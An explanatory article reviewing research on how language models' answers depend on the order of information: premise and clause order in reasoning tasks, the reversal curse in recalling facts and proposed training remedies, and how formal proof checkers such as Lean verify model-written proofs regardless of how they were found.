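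| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1: accuracy | GPT-4.1: same answer | GPT-5: accuracy | GPT-5: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sent again) | 93.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Premises reshuffled | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| All premises reworded | 84.1% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% |
| Reworded and reshuffled | 84.1% | 79.7% | 82.9% | 81.2% |

Reshuffling the premises changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewording every premise in its converse form, with "behind" in place of "in front of", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. Shuffling the reworded premises made almost no difference.

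The 1.4-point difference is very weak evidence about whether premise order still mattered for these models. The original prompts already listed the premises in random order, so reshuffling them only produced a second random order. Average accuracy should be about the same for both, however strongly order affects individual answers.

The paired answers are more informative. GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 7.4% of puzzles after a reshuffle and on 3.6% when given the identical prompt again, a difference of 3.8 points. For GPT-5 the figures are 8.9% and 6.3%, a difference of 2.6 points. Each figure is based on about 1,800 pairs, so these effects are probably real, though small. They are much smaller than the effect of rewording, which changed almost 20% of answers in both models.

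So the two studies do not contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues compared an order that follows the solution with orders that do not, while Jiang and Zhai compared two orders that were both unrelated to the solution. Jiang and Zhai also measured the effect of a helpful order by accident, when an early version of their program printed the list of names in the same order as the line of people, which gave away the answer. Without any training on the puzzles, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with that list and 77.3% once the names were shuffled.

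Another reason not to generalize from the small effect of reshuffling is that a model can answer these puzzles from a single premise. The question is always about the two ends of the line, and each end person appears in only one statement. If that statement puts Heather in front of someone, Heather must be first. A model using this shortcut never has to link premises, which is the step where order hurt performance in the earlier experiments. The researchers acknowledge the shortcut and do not claim that the puzzles test multistep inference. They also ran a second task with if-then rules, much closer to the problems about Alice, but kept those rules in a fixed order.

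### What more reasoning changes

The GPT-5 results above come from the lowest reasoning setting. Jiang and Zhai tested GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, but this time they changed order and wording together, so their results don't show the effect of order alone.

| Reasoning effort | Up to 1,024 people: original | Up to 1,024: changed | Up to 1,024: same answer | 2,048 people: original | 2,048: changed | 2,048: same answer |
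|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

In puzzles with up to 1,024 people, reasoning removes nearly all of the effect of changing the prompt. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to the original and changed prompts on 79.2% of puzzles, compared with 90.3% when the identical prompt was sent twice. At medium reasoning effort, the figures were 98.4% and 98.8%, so the change had almost no effect beyond chance variation.

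At 2,048 people, the model at high effort solved 94% of the original puzzles but only 65% of the changed ones. These figures imply that it solved the original but not the changed version in about 31% of pairs, and the reverse in only 2%. None of its answers was cut off, so it had not run out of room. Low effort has a better figure in the "same answer" column, but its accuracy was only 53% to 65%, and about a third of its pairs must have been wrong both times.

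The failure at 2,048 people cannot be attributed to length alone, because the researchers also changed how they chose which premises to reword. In puzzles with up to 1,024 people, they reworded only statements from one end of the line. At 2,048, each statement had an even chance of being reworded, so "in front of" and "behind" were mixed throughout. On shorter puzzles, scattering the same number of reworded statements along the line lowered accuracy in 43 of 50 combinations of model and vocabulary. This mixing probably accounts for part of the drop at 2,048, though nobody has measured how much.

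Training a model to answer correctly had a less reassuring effect than reasoning did. After reinforcement learning on related puzzles, the small model Qwen3.5-9B was more accurate and repeated its answer to an identical prompt 93.7% of the time, up from 64.8%. Agreement between its answers to the original and changed prompts rose less, from 57.3% to 73.3%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 7.5 points to 20.4.

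Nobody appears to have repeated the proof-order experiment, with graded proofs, on GPT-5.4 or any later leading model, or to have shuffled premises on those models without also rewording them. The nearest evidence on other companies' models comes from *LGMT* (2026), a tool that rewrites logic problems without changing the answer and then checks for inconsistent verdicts. Across six models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek Reasoner, restructuring the premises produced inconsistencies in 16.33% of cases, compared with 33.06% for renaming the symbols and 33.78% for rewriting the conclusion. Restructuring may involve more than reordering, so 16.33% can't be taken as the rate at which reordering alone changes verdicts, but the ranking agrees with the finding that rewording does more harm than shuffling.

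### Clause order in satisfiability problems

A task that can't be solved from a single premise would be a better test. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses satisfiability problems, which ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition, or clause, has a form such as "Either A is false or B is true (or both)". When the clauses can all hold, the model has to give a true or false value for every letter. A program checks these values against the clauses, so a correct guess of "yes" alone gets no credit.

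The researchers generated four families of problems and gave them to four open-weight reasoning models, first with the clauses in the order the generator built them and then in a random order. Clause order had a statistically significant effect in all four families. The effect was weakest for problems whose clauses form a long loop of implications ending in a contradiction.

Shuffling helped in one family of problems, EquivalenceCore, which makes many letters equal to, or the opposite of, a few others. Stating that Q is the opposite of P takes two clauses, one requiring at least one of the two letters to be true and the other requiring at least one to be false. The generator puts these clauses side by side, where one might expect them to be easiest to use. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that the neighbouring clauses formed misleading patterns that led the models to commit early to the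 wrong structure. This explanation is a guess, and it fits poorly with their own observation that the models correctly identified the equivalences when the clauses were in the generator's order.

Another of their tests used the MonoBridge family of problems, in which one group of clauses is easy to satisfy by making all its variables true and another by making all its variables false. A single bridge clause connects the groups and can conflict with those assignments. The bridge's position made no significant difference to how often models made errors. If models worked through clauses strictly from top to bottom, a bridge near the end should cause more errors because they would have to revise more. According to the researchers, many of the models began by restating the problem as an unordered set of constraints.

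Some of the measured effect may also come from length limits. The researchers marked an answer wrong if the model hit the limit before finishing, which happened in 30.5% of answers from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small Microsoft model, but in none from GPT-OSS-120B. A premise order that made a model write more could therefore lower its score even if the model reasoned just as well.

### Using information in the order it arrives

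The order of the premises can affect a model's reasoning even though the model can read the whole prompt before it writes anything. In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn from human text to mention things in the order they were given. This habit causes problems only when a solution needs them in a different order.

The researchers took their idea from Befunge, an obscure programming language in which a program can run right to left as well as left to right. They asked GPT-4o to predict the output of very short programs. It did best on programs that ran only left to right, the order in which it received the symbols, and much worse on those that started at the right-hand end.

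They then tested mathematics problems. For each problem, GPT-4o listed the given conditions in the order a known solution used them, then rewrote the problem once with the conditions in that order and once with them in reverse. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the originals and both rewrites up to 15 times each. Problems in solution order were consistently easier than the originals. Reversing the order usually made problems harder, but the effect was smaller, and in two of the four pairings of model and test the reversed problems were slightly easier than the originals. Since rewriting can also make a problem clearer, the fairest comparison is between the two rewrites, and the ones in solution order were easier.

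DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, showed the same pattern when success meant at least one correct attempt, but the differences were marginal when most attempts had to be correct. A helpful order did not matter most when the model was allowed few tokens. Zhou and colleagues had expected that it would, because it would save the model the work of rearranging the information.

Their last piece of evidence is a measure they call verbalization flexibility. They gave 12 models nonsense problems that looked like mathematics, and compared the order of the invented words in each problem with their order in the reply. The score is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Models with higher scores tended to place higher in public rankings for coding and mathematics, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85.

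However, this measure picks up repetition as well as reordering. If a problem mentions a, b and c, a reply that mentions them in the order c, b, a scores 0.67. A reply that goes through them in the original order but names each one three times also scores 0.67, because six of its nine mentions are extra. Models that reason at length repeat themselves, and the three highest scores all belong to such models. The researchers reply that normalizing by length deals with this and that the pattern also holds among the reasoning models alone. But normalizing only limits the problem, and the sample includes few reasoning models. The rewritten mathematics problems are much better evidence for their explanation than this correlation.

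Other results suggest that order-sensitivity depends on what is being reordered. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, used puzzles with several valid solutions, in which a model assigns five values to five entities subject to rules such as "E1 is not in V2". When they reversed the order in which the prompt introduced the values, the share of answers giving the solution favoured by the new order rose by 38 to 42 percentage points. Reversing the order of each entity's listed restrictions changed that share by only 4 to 7 points.

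This fits a simple search procedure that checks every restriction, wherever it appears, but tries the possible values one by one and stops at the first complete solution. The models' answers matched a search that starts with the entity with the fewest remaining options more often than a search that takes the entities in name order. Where the two searches led to different solutions, 42% to 48% of answers matched the first and 11% to 16% matched the second. Hou and Tang present this as a description of the answers, not of what happens inside the models.

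Their puzzles also show that a changed answer is not always a mistake, because each puzzle has several correct answers and reordering the prompt can move the model from one to another. Randomizing the presentation gave a much wider spread of solutions, while the share of valid answers fell by at most 3 points on these puzzles. The link between accuracy and flips in the previous section does not apply here, because it assumed a single correct answer, and a model could change its answer on every one of these puzzles without being wrong.

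The better premise order can differ between models, even on the same kind of inference. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this for arguments with just two premises, a generalization that allows exceptions and a statement about a particular case. In one form of argument, putting the particular case first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. In another form, the better order depended on whether the prompt included worked examples. These are old models, but the results are hard to explain by a single preference for solution order, because the same order should then help all of them on the same kind of inference.

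Premise order also affects people. Chen and colleagues cite experiments from 1997 in which order made little difference when people inferred "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". But people found it easier to infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q" when "not Q" came first. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a related effect in models. On questions chosen because they tend to lead people into fallacies, reversing the premises significantly reduced the fallacies in most of the models tested.

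Order seems to matter much less once the reasoning is done. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract an answer from a finished chain of reasoning whose lines had been shuffled. Shuffling did not change the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This task is easier than solving the problem, since a finished chain may come close to stating the answer. Still, the result suggests that the difficulty with reordered premises lies more in deciding what to use next than in reading text that is out of order.

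### Answer invariance and representation invariance

Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that more accurate models tend to preserve the order of the premises in their internal representations. One might instead expect a model that handles reordered premises well to convert them internally into a common form that omits their order.

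The test problems list values of functions, such as F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, and ask for G(F(3)). The model has to go from 3 to 7 to −2 and ignore the other two lines. Tao gave 16 open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 100 problems in each of three settings and showed every problem in the same 50 orders. For each prompt, Tao averaged the model's internal numbers over all the tokens to get one list, or vector, before the model began its answer. Grouping the vectors by the order of the lines gives a measure of how distinctly a model represents each order:

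separation = (spread of the group averages) / (spread of the problems within each group)

Both spreads are average squared distances. A model that discarded order would score close to zero.

Models with higher separation were more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.86 for two-step problems with four irrelevant chains, 0.73 for two-step problems with seven, and 0.62 for three-step problems. Larger models tend to be more accurate, so Tao also controlled for size. The correlation remained significant in both two-step settings, but in the three-step setting it fell to 0.47 and was no longer significant (p = 0.078).

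The correlation does not show that keeping track of order helps a model reason. The measure may pick up superficial traces of position, as Tao notes, and a model can have high average accuracy over 50 orders without giving the same answer under all of them. Regardless of the correlation, a model can give the same answer under every order even if its internal states differ, because its final step can turn many different states into one answer. A person can likewise remember which premise came first and still draw the right conclusion. So finding that a model represents two orderings differently does not by itself show a fault in its reasoning.

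Consistent answers also don't show that a model uses the information it represents well. When Jiang and Zhai tested Qwen3.5-9B on problems about short lines of people, a simple linear classifier could read the correct answer from the model's internal states almost perfectly, yet the model answered "yes" to more than 90% of the questions. In another small model, Qwen3-8B, they switched off four attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. This made the model more consistent by removing some of the information it needed to answer. Agreement between the original and changed prompts rose from 81% to 93%, but accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original prompts and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the changed ones.

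## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction

A model can also be sensitive to an order that appears nowhere in its prompt: the order in which its training text stated a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed this with invented celebrities. They had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions and paired them at random, so no model could have met the facts before. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of new texts. For 30 of the facts, every text put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, every text put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the test questions used new ones. The largest GPT-3 model gave these shares of correct answers:

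| Order in training text | Asked for the name, given the description | Asked for the description, given the name |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Each column contains one kind of question, so the difference between its rows comes from the order of the training text. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because the researchers required an exact match, which is harder with a description than with a name. The reversal curse is not a flip as defined for prompts, because the questions in the two directions have different correct answers.

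To check whether the model had learned something about the reverse direction that was too weak to show in its answers, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability it gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random one. They found no significant difference across four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. The training texts also included 30 other facts stated in both orders, which could have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed, but this did not help.

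The most important control put the fact in the prompt. After three worked examples, the same GPT-3 models read a statement in one order and answered a question that needed it in the other. Seven of the eight combinations of model size and direction scored 100%, and the eighth scored 96.67%. So the models could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when "A is B" was in the prompt, and the failure lies in recalling what they learned in training.

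The researchers also looked for the effect in facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it ten times for a child of each of these parents, and it named the celebrity at least once for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Tom Cruise as her son.

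This second result is weaker evidence than the first. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the selection favours that direction. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text stated each fact in each order. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, but this is less likely because Llama-1 models, which were not trained to avoid such questions, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

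### When a reversal is valid

"A is B" is convenient shorthand, but it can suggest that exchanging two names always preserves a fact. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, state the condition more exactly. If R is a relation and R⁻¹ is its inverse, then

A R B supports B R⁻¹ A

If Mary is the mother of Tom, then Tom has Mary as his mother. This reversal is valid because "has as mother" is the inverse of "is the mother of". Exchanging only the names gives "Tom is the mother of Mary", which is false. Exchanging the names is valid only when the relation is its own inverse, as "is married to" is.

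A fair test also needs a reverse question with a definite answer. If the fact is that Tom was born in Paris, the reverse question "Who was born in Paris?" has many correct answers, and a model that names someone else has not made a mistake. Berglund and colleagues asked the model ten times to name a parent's child, because a celebrity may have siblings. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used web searches to discard any fact whose questions had several answers.

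A model could also do well on a reversal test by swapping names whether or not the swap is valid. A tester can check for this by including relations for which the swap is wrong. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain how a model learns which reversals are valid.

### Why next-token training teaches one direction

Training a next-token model to give B a higher probability after A need not raise the probability it gives to A after B. These probabilities describe different strings, one in which B follows A and one in which A follows B, so Bayes' theorem does not relate them. The theorem applies when P(A | B) and P(B | A) describe the same joint event. In that case P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B), so if P(B | A) rises while P(A) and P(B) stay the same, P(A | B) must rise too.

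Jeon and colleagues work through the simplest case, a one-layer model and a two-token text, "A B". Write w(A→B) for the amount that seeing A adds to the score of B as the next token. The model turns scores into probabilities:

P(B | A) = exp w(A→B) / Σ exp w(A→C), summed over every token C

1. All the weights start at zero, so every token is equally likely to follow A.
2. The model sees A and has to predict B. Training raises w(A→B) and lowers w(A→C) for every other token C.
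3. With enough repetition, P(B | A) approaches 1.
4. B is never in the context when the model makes this prediction, so the weights leading from B play no part in it. Training leaves w(B→A) at zero.

P(A | B) therefore stays at its starting value, which is 0.1% for a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, however long training lasts. If the text mentions A again after B, the model is also trained to predict A from B. For example, a biography that says "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" and later begins a sentence with "As the first woman in space, Tereshkova" provides training in both directions.

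Large models have many layers and share weights among facts, so this proof does not show that they can never learn a reversal. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found conditions in which ordinary next-token models learn one. They represented each person and each relation by a single learned vector instead of a written name. They trained the models on facts about one group of people in both directions and facts about another group in only one. The models then ranked possible answers to the reverse questions about the second group. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct answer always comes first, was between 0.81 and 0.98.

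The difficulty arises when people's names consist of several tokens, some of which also appear in other people's names. Wang and Sun conjecture that a model then represents a person differently when reading the name than when about to produce it, and so fails to connect the two representations. Their result shows that next-token training can sometimes teach the reverse direction, although it isn't guaranteed to.

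### Separating order from the meaning of relations

A model might fail to name Mary's son because it hasn't learned that "son" is the inverse of "mother". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, designed an experiment to rule out this explanation. They generated short paragraphs about families and friendships among people with made-up names, and trained small models only on these. For most of the people, the paragraphs gave both a relation and its inverse, but for a test group they gave only one, such as "A is the father of B".

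The researchers could then test the effect of order separately from meaning. To answer "Who is the son of A?", the model has to treat "son" as the inverse of "father", but it still goes from A to B, as the training sentence did. Accuracy on such questions exceeded 95% under the best training conditions. Accuracy was far lower on questions like "Who is the father of B?", which repeat the relation in the training sentence but require the model to go from B to A.

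The gap between the two orders was about as large for friendships as for fathers and sons. If trouble with inverses had caused the failure, the gap should have been smaller for friendships, because "is a friend of" is its own inverse. Zhu and colleagues also stated each person's job in both orders, as in "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef", and the gap almost disappeared for these facts.

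This is good evidence that order causes the failure in these models, but they were small and trained on templated text, mostly with one run per setting. The researchers did not repeat the comparison between the two orders on a model pretrained on ordinary text. The result for jobs also helps explain why the 30 two-way facts in the original experiment did not help. A model seems to need the particular fact in both orders, and seeing other facts in both orders may not be enough.

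### Remedies that change the training text

The most direct remedy is to train on the missing order too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train on every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. They argue that more ordinary text cannot replace this, because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in the other order even in trillions of tokens.

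In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to overcome the curse without stating any fact in reverse. They add sentences to the training text that carry no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and call these the Identity Bridge. They prove that this lets a one-layer model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" answer who Bob's wife is. Training favours the simplest set of weights that fits the text, and with the added sentences, those weights also link Bob back to Alice. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so it does not explain how a model learns which relations are inverses.

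The researchers tested this on a real model by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 100 invented couples. With the plain version, "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never gave the reverse answers. A longer version raised accuracy on questions such as "Who is Bob's wife?" from about zero to about 50%. It consisted of "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", "The name of Bob is Bob", and the original fact repeated six times.

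This remedy seems fragile. The model first learned to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob, and it never entirely stopped doing so. Success also depended on weight decay, a training setting that penalizes large weights. Accuracy was 55% with weight decay at 0.30 but 12% at 0.15. Name length mattered even more, with accuracy close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long. This fits Wang and Sun's finding that reversal is easiest when each person has a single representation.

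### Models that fill in blanks

Another remedy changes what the model predicts. A masked diffusion model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and it generates text by filling in blanks. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two such models and three next-token models on facts stated in one direction. The table shows results for four of these five models on two sets of facts, one about parents and children and one, T-REx, about general relations.

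| Model | Type | Parent to child: trained direction | Parent to child: reverse | T-REx: trained direction | T-REx: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Masked diffusion | 76.7% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B | Masked diffusion | 62.0% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Next-token | 89.9% | 0.5% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Next-token | 99.0% | 3.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The fifth model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, scored 15.9% on reverse questions about parents and children, somewhat better than the Qwen models, but 2.8% on T-REx. Jeon and colleagues included Qwen-3.5 to test whether a reasoning model avoids the curse, and they conclude that it does not. But they limited every answer to 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room to reason. The result shows that a recent next-token model can still fail completely when it answers immediately.

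Hiding tokens seems an obvious explanation for the advantage of masked diffusion. When the program hides A in "A is B", the model has to recover A from B, which is what the reverse question asks. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is incomplete, because in training B stood to the right of the blank and in the reverse question it stands to the left. Their explanation divides B's contribution to the score of A into two factors:

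contribution = a × w(B→A)

Here a is the attention from the blank to B, and w(B→A) is the strength of B as evidence for A. With rotary encoding, position affects a but not w(B→A). Training with B on the right therefore increases w(B→A), which the model can also use when B is on the left if it still attends to B.

In tests of one-layer models that differed only in position encoding, reverse accuracy on ten-token sequences was 11.5% with an encoding that mixes position into the evidence, 43.1% with rotary encoding, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention by distance. A next-token model of the same size scored zero. The proofs apply only to the one-layer model, although LLaDA and Dream showed the same general pattern during training.

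### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions might store a single fact it can use either way, or it might store A-to-B and B-to-A separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models trained to restore hidden tokens to see which they do. The models included BERT, which reads in both directions, and Gemma-3 4B, a next-token model that was shown each text with blanks and trained to write it out in full. On reverse questions about the invented celebrities, BERT scored 86.4% and Gemma 45.0%, while models given ordinary next-token training scored almost zero. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers stopped hiding the first entity of each fact, so that the models never practised recovering it.

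Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. In both kinds of model, the two states were far apart. To test whether a consistent change leads from a fact to its reverse, they trained a linear classifier to recognize the difference between the two states. In Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts. In BERT, it confused reversals mainly with other facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions separately.

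The distances alone are modest evidence for this. The researchers took each state just before the model answered, and the answer is B in one direction and A in the other, so the states should differ somewhat even if both came from one stored fact. The researchers also acknowledge that the classifier could have missed a nonlinear connection. The experiment in which they stopped hiding the first entity is more convincing, because practice in one direction produced no success in the other.

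Editing experiments also suggest that models store the two directions of a fact separately. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) changed individual facts by altering the weights of LLaDA and Dream. Earlier editing methods, adapted to these models, left reverse recall unchanged, although editing a single shared fact should have changed the answers in both directions. When Guo and colleagues fitted separate new values for the forward and reverse directions, accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream.

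The model analyzed by Jeon and colleagues also has a separate entry for each direction of recall, although they describe forward and reverse questions as sharing stored evidence. The shared evidence is w(B→A), which is used to recover A from B whether B stands to the left or the right. Recovering B from A depends on a separate number, w(A→B), which training raises when it hides B.

The Identity Bridge comes closest to deriving one direction from the other, because the model is never trained to produce Alice when given Bob. But in the proof, the forward and reverse links are in different blocks of weights, and the bridge works by filling the reverse block. None of these remedies has so far been shown to make a model store a single fact that works in both directions. The evidence favours two entries, one for each direction, which a remedy may link more or less closely.

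### The effect in current large models

Large models are trained on text that states many facts in both orders, so their failures are much less severe than those in the fine-tuning experiments. Calderon and colleagues measured these failures in 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The Wikipedia text mentions the band first, so asking where Oasis first played is a direct question and asking which band first played there is a reverse one. They considered only facts that a model had encoded, meaning it could supply the second item when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They asked each question eight times and required more than half of the answers to be right.

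Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5's gap of about 9 points doesn't show how it would do on a fact that appeared in only one order in its training data, because other pages may state the tested facts in the reverse order. The test for encoding also favours direct questions, since it too asks for the second item. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, so counting only encoded facts can explain only part of the gap.

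The gap disappeared when the researchers offered multiple-choice options. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. A simpler explanation is that the models use only the direction they learned. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk and do the same for each of the other bands, so it can recognize the right answer without a link from the club to the band.

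Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. A model that writes down several candidate bands could check each one in the direction it learned, just as it could with printed options, although nobody has shown that this explains the gain. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning helps models recall simple facts that need no chain of deduction. However, a model that invents a fact while reasoning is more likely to give a false answer. Models also don't make the best use of reasoning by default. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), further reinforcement learning can teach them to reason in ways that improve recall.

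### What a correct answer in one direction verifies

Suppose someone checks whether a model knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother. The reasoning might go as follows:

1. The model correctly answers "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?"
2. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then he is her son.
3. Therefore, the model can answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

Both premises were true of GPT-4 in 2023, and the conclusion was false. The second premise is about the family, and the conclusion is about what the model can recall. The argument needs a further premise, that a model able to recall a fact in one direction can also recall it in the other, and this is what the experiments refute. Calderon and colleagues build the point into their definition of knowledge, which requires correct answers to two direct and two reverse questions. (Whether a model that answers in only one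 direction believes the fact is a separate matter.)

A correct answer is evidence that the model can recall the fact in the direction tested, and it is still correct if the model later fails in the other direction. A wrong answer to the reverse question does not show that the model lacks the fact altogether, so it is not enough to confirm that a model has lost a piece of information. If an engineer edits a model to replace an outdated fact and tests only the forward question, the model may pass and still give the old answer to the reverse question.

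## Formal checking of a model's answers and proofs

Order-sensitivity might seem to make it impossible to verify anything a model concludes. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a conclusion follows from some premises does not depend on their order.
2. A model's answer to that question sometimes does.
3. Therefore, the model does not reliably determine what follows from what.
4. Therefore, nobody can verify the model's conclusions.

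The argument's premises are true, and they do imply that the model is unreliable. If a model answers yes when a problem's premises come in one order and no when they come in another, one of the answers is wrong. The argument fails at its last step, which assumes that people can verify a conclusion only if a reliable process produced it. Anyone can confirm a guess that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying the two numbers, however the guess was made. A checker can likewise verify a proof without knowing how it was found.

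The argument does have some force against an answer given without a proof, such as the bare claim that C follows. With no proof to check, anyone who wants to trust the answer has to rely on the model's track record or solve the problem again.

### What a proof checker accepts

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel is a small program that decides whether a proof is valid. This is the deduction of C from "If A then B", "If B then C" and "A", written in Lean:

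```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop)
    (h1 : A → B) (h2 : B → C) (a : A) : C :=
  h2 (h1 a)
```

The second line names the three premises, h1, h2 and a, and gives the conclusion, C. The last line is the proof, which applies h1 to a to get a proof of B, then applies h2 to that to get a proof of C. The kernel checks that h1 and h2 can each be applied this way and that the result is a proof of exactly C.

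The same last line works for all six orders of the premises, because it refers to them by name. When Chen and colleagues reordered premises, the most common error they saw was that the model used a fact it had not yet derived. The kernel also catches this error. A proof that treated B as given would fail, because none of the premises is a proof of B.

Longer proofs usually consist of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression". *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes a valid proof as a sequence of tactics that transforms the theorem's starting goal until no goals remain. The tactics build an expression like the one above, and the kernel checks it, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is faulty too.

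Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and gives a warning instead of an error. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) found this or a similar placeholder in 12 of 1,902 model-written proofs that had passed Lean's check and been judged faithful to the original by another model. Anyone relying on Lean should therefore confirm that a proof has no such placeholders and adds no axioms of its own.

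Fermat's Last Theorem is a recent example of what a checker makes possible. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in the 1990s. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* that the theorem is now provable in Lean, and they credit Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company's models presumably failed many times first, and the order of material in a prompt may have caused some of those failures, but they don't affect the finished proof. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel only has to check that the Lean statement and its definitions match Fermat's claim, which is far easier than following the proof.

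### Missed proofs and false theorems

A proof system is sound if it accepts only statements that follow, and complete if it finds a proof of every statement that does. If the formal statement is correct, a model paired with Lean is as sound as Lean's kernel, no matter how order-sensitive the model is. Order-sensitivity makes the pair less complete, because the model may miss a proof under one ordering that it would find under another.

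Olejniczak and colleagues measured how many proofs models miss when a statement changes form. They took 488 competition problems already written in Lean and added 5 to 15 rewritten versions of each, all certified in Lean as equivalent to the original. Some rewrites reorder parts of a statement and others change its notation or algebra, but the published scores do not separate the two kinds.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open-weight model trained to write Lean proofs, made eight attempts at each statement. On one half of the problems, it proved 78.4% of the originals and 71.1% of randomly chosen rewrites. On the other half, the figures were 61.7% and 59.7%. For some problems, the model failed in all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in all 16 at a rewritten version. The model missed proofs in these cases, but Lean accepted no false theorems as a result. The main tests used small models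 that write a proof in one pass without long reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ in leading systems.

### Certificates for yes and for no

A certificate is evidence that makes an answer easy to check. In the satisfiability problems of Es-sebbani and colleagues, the values a model assigns to the letters are the certificate that all the clauses can be true at once.

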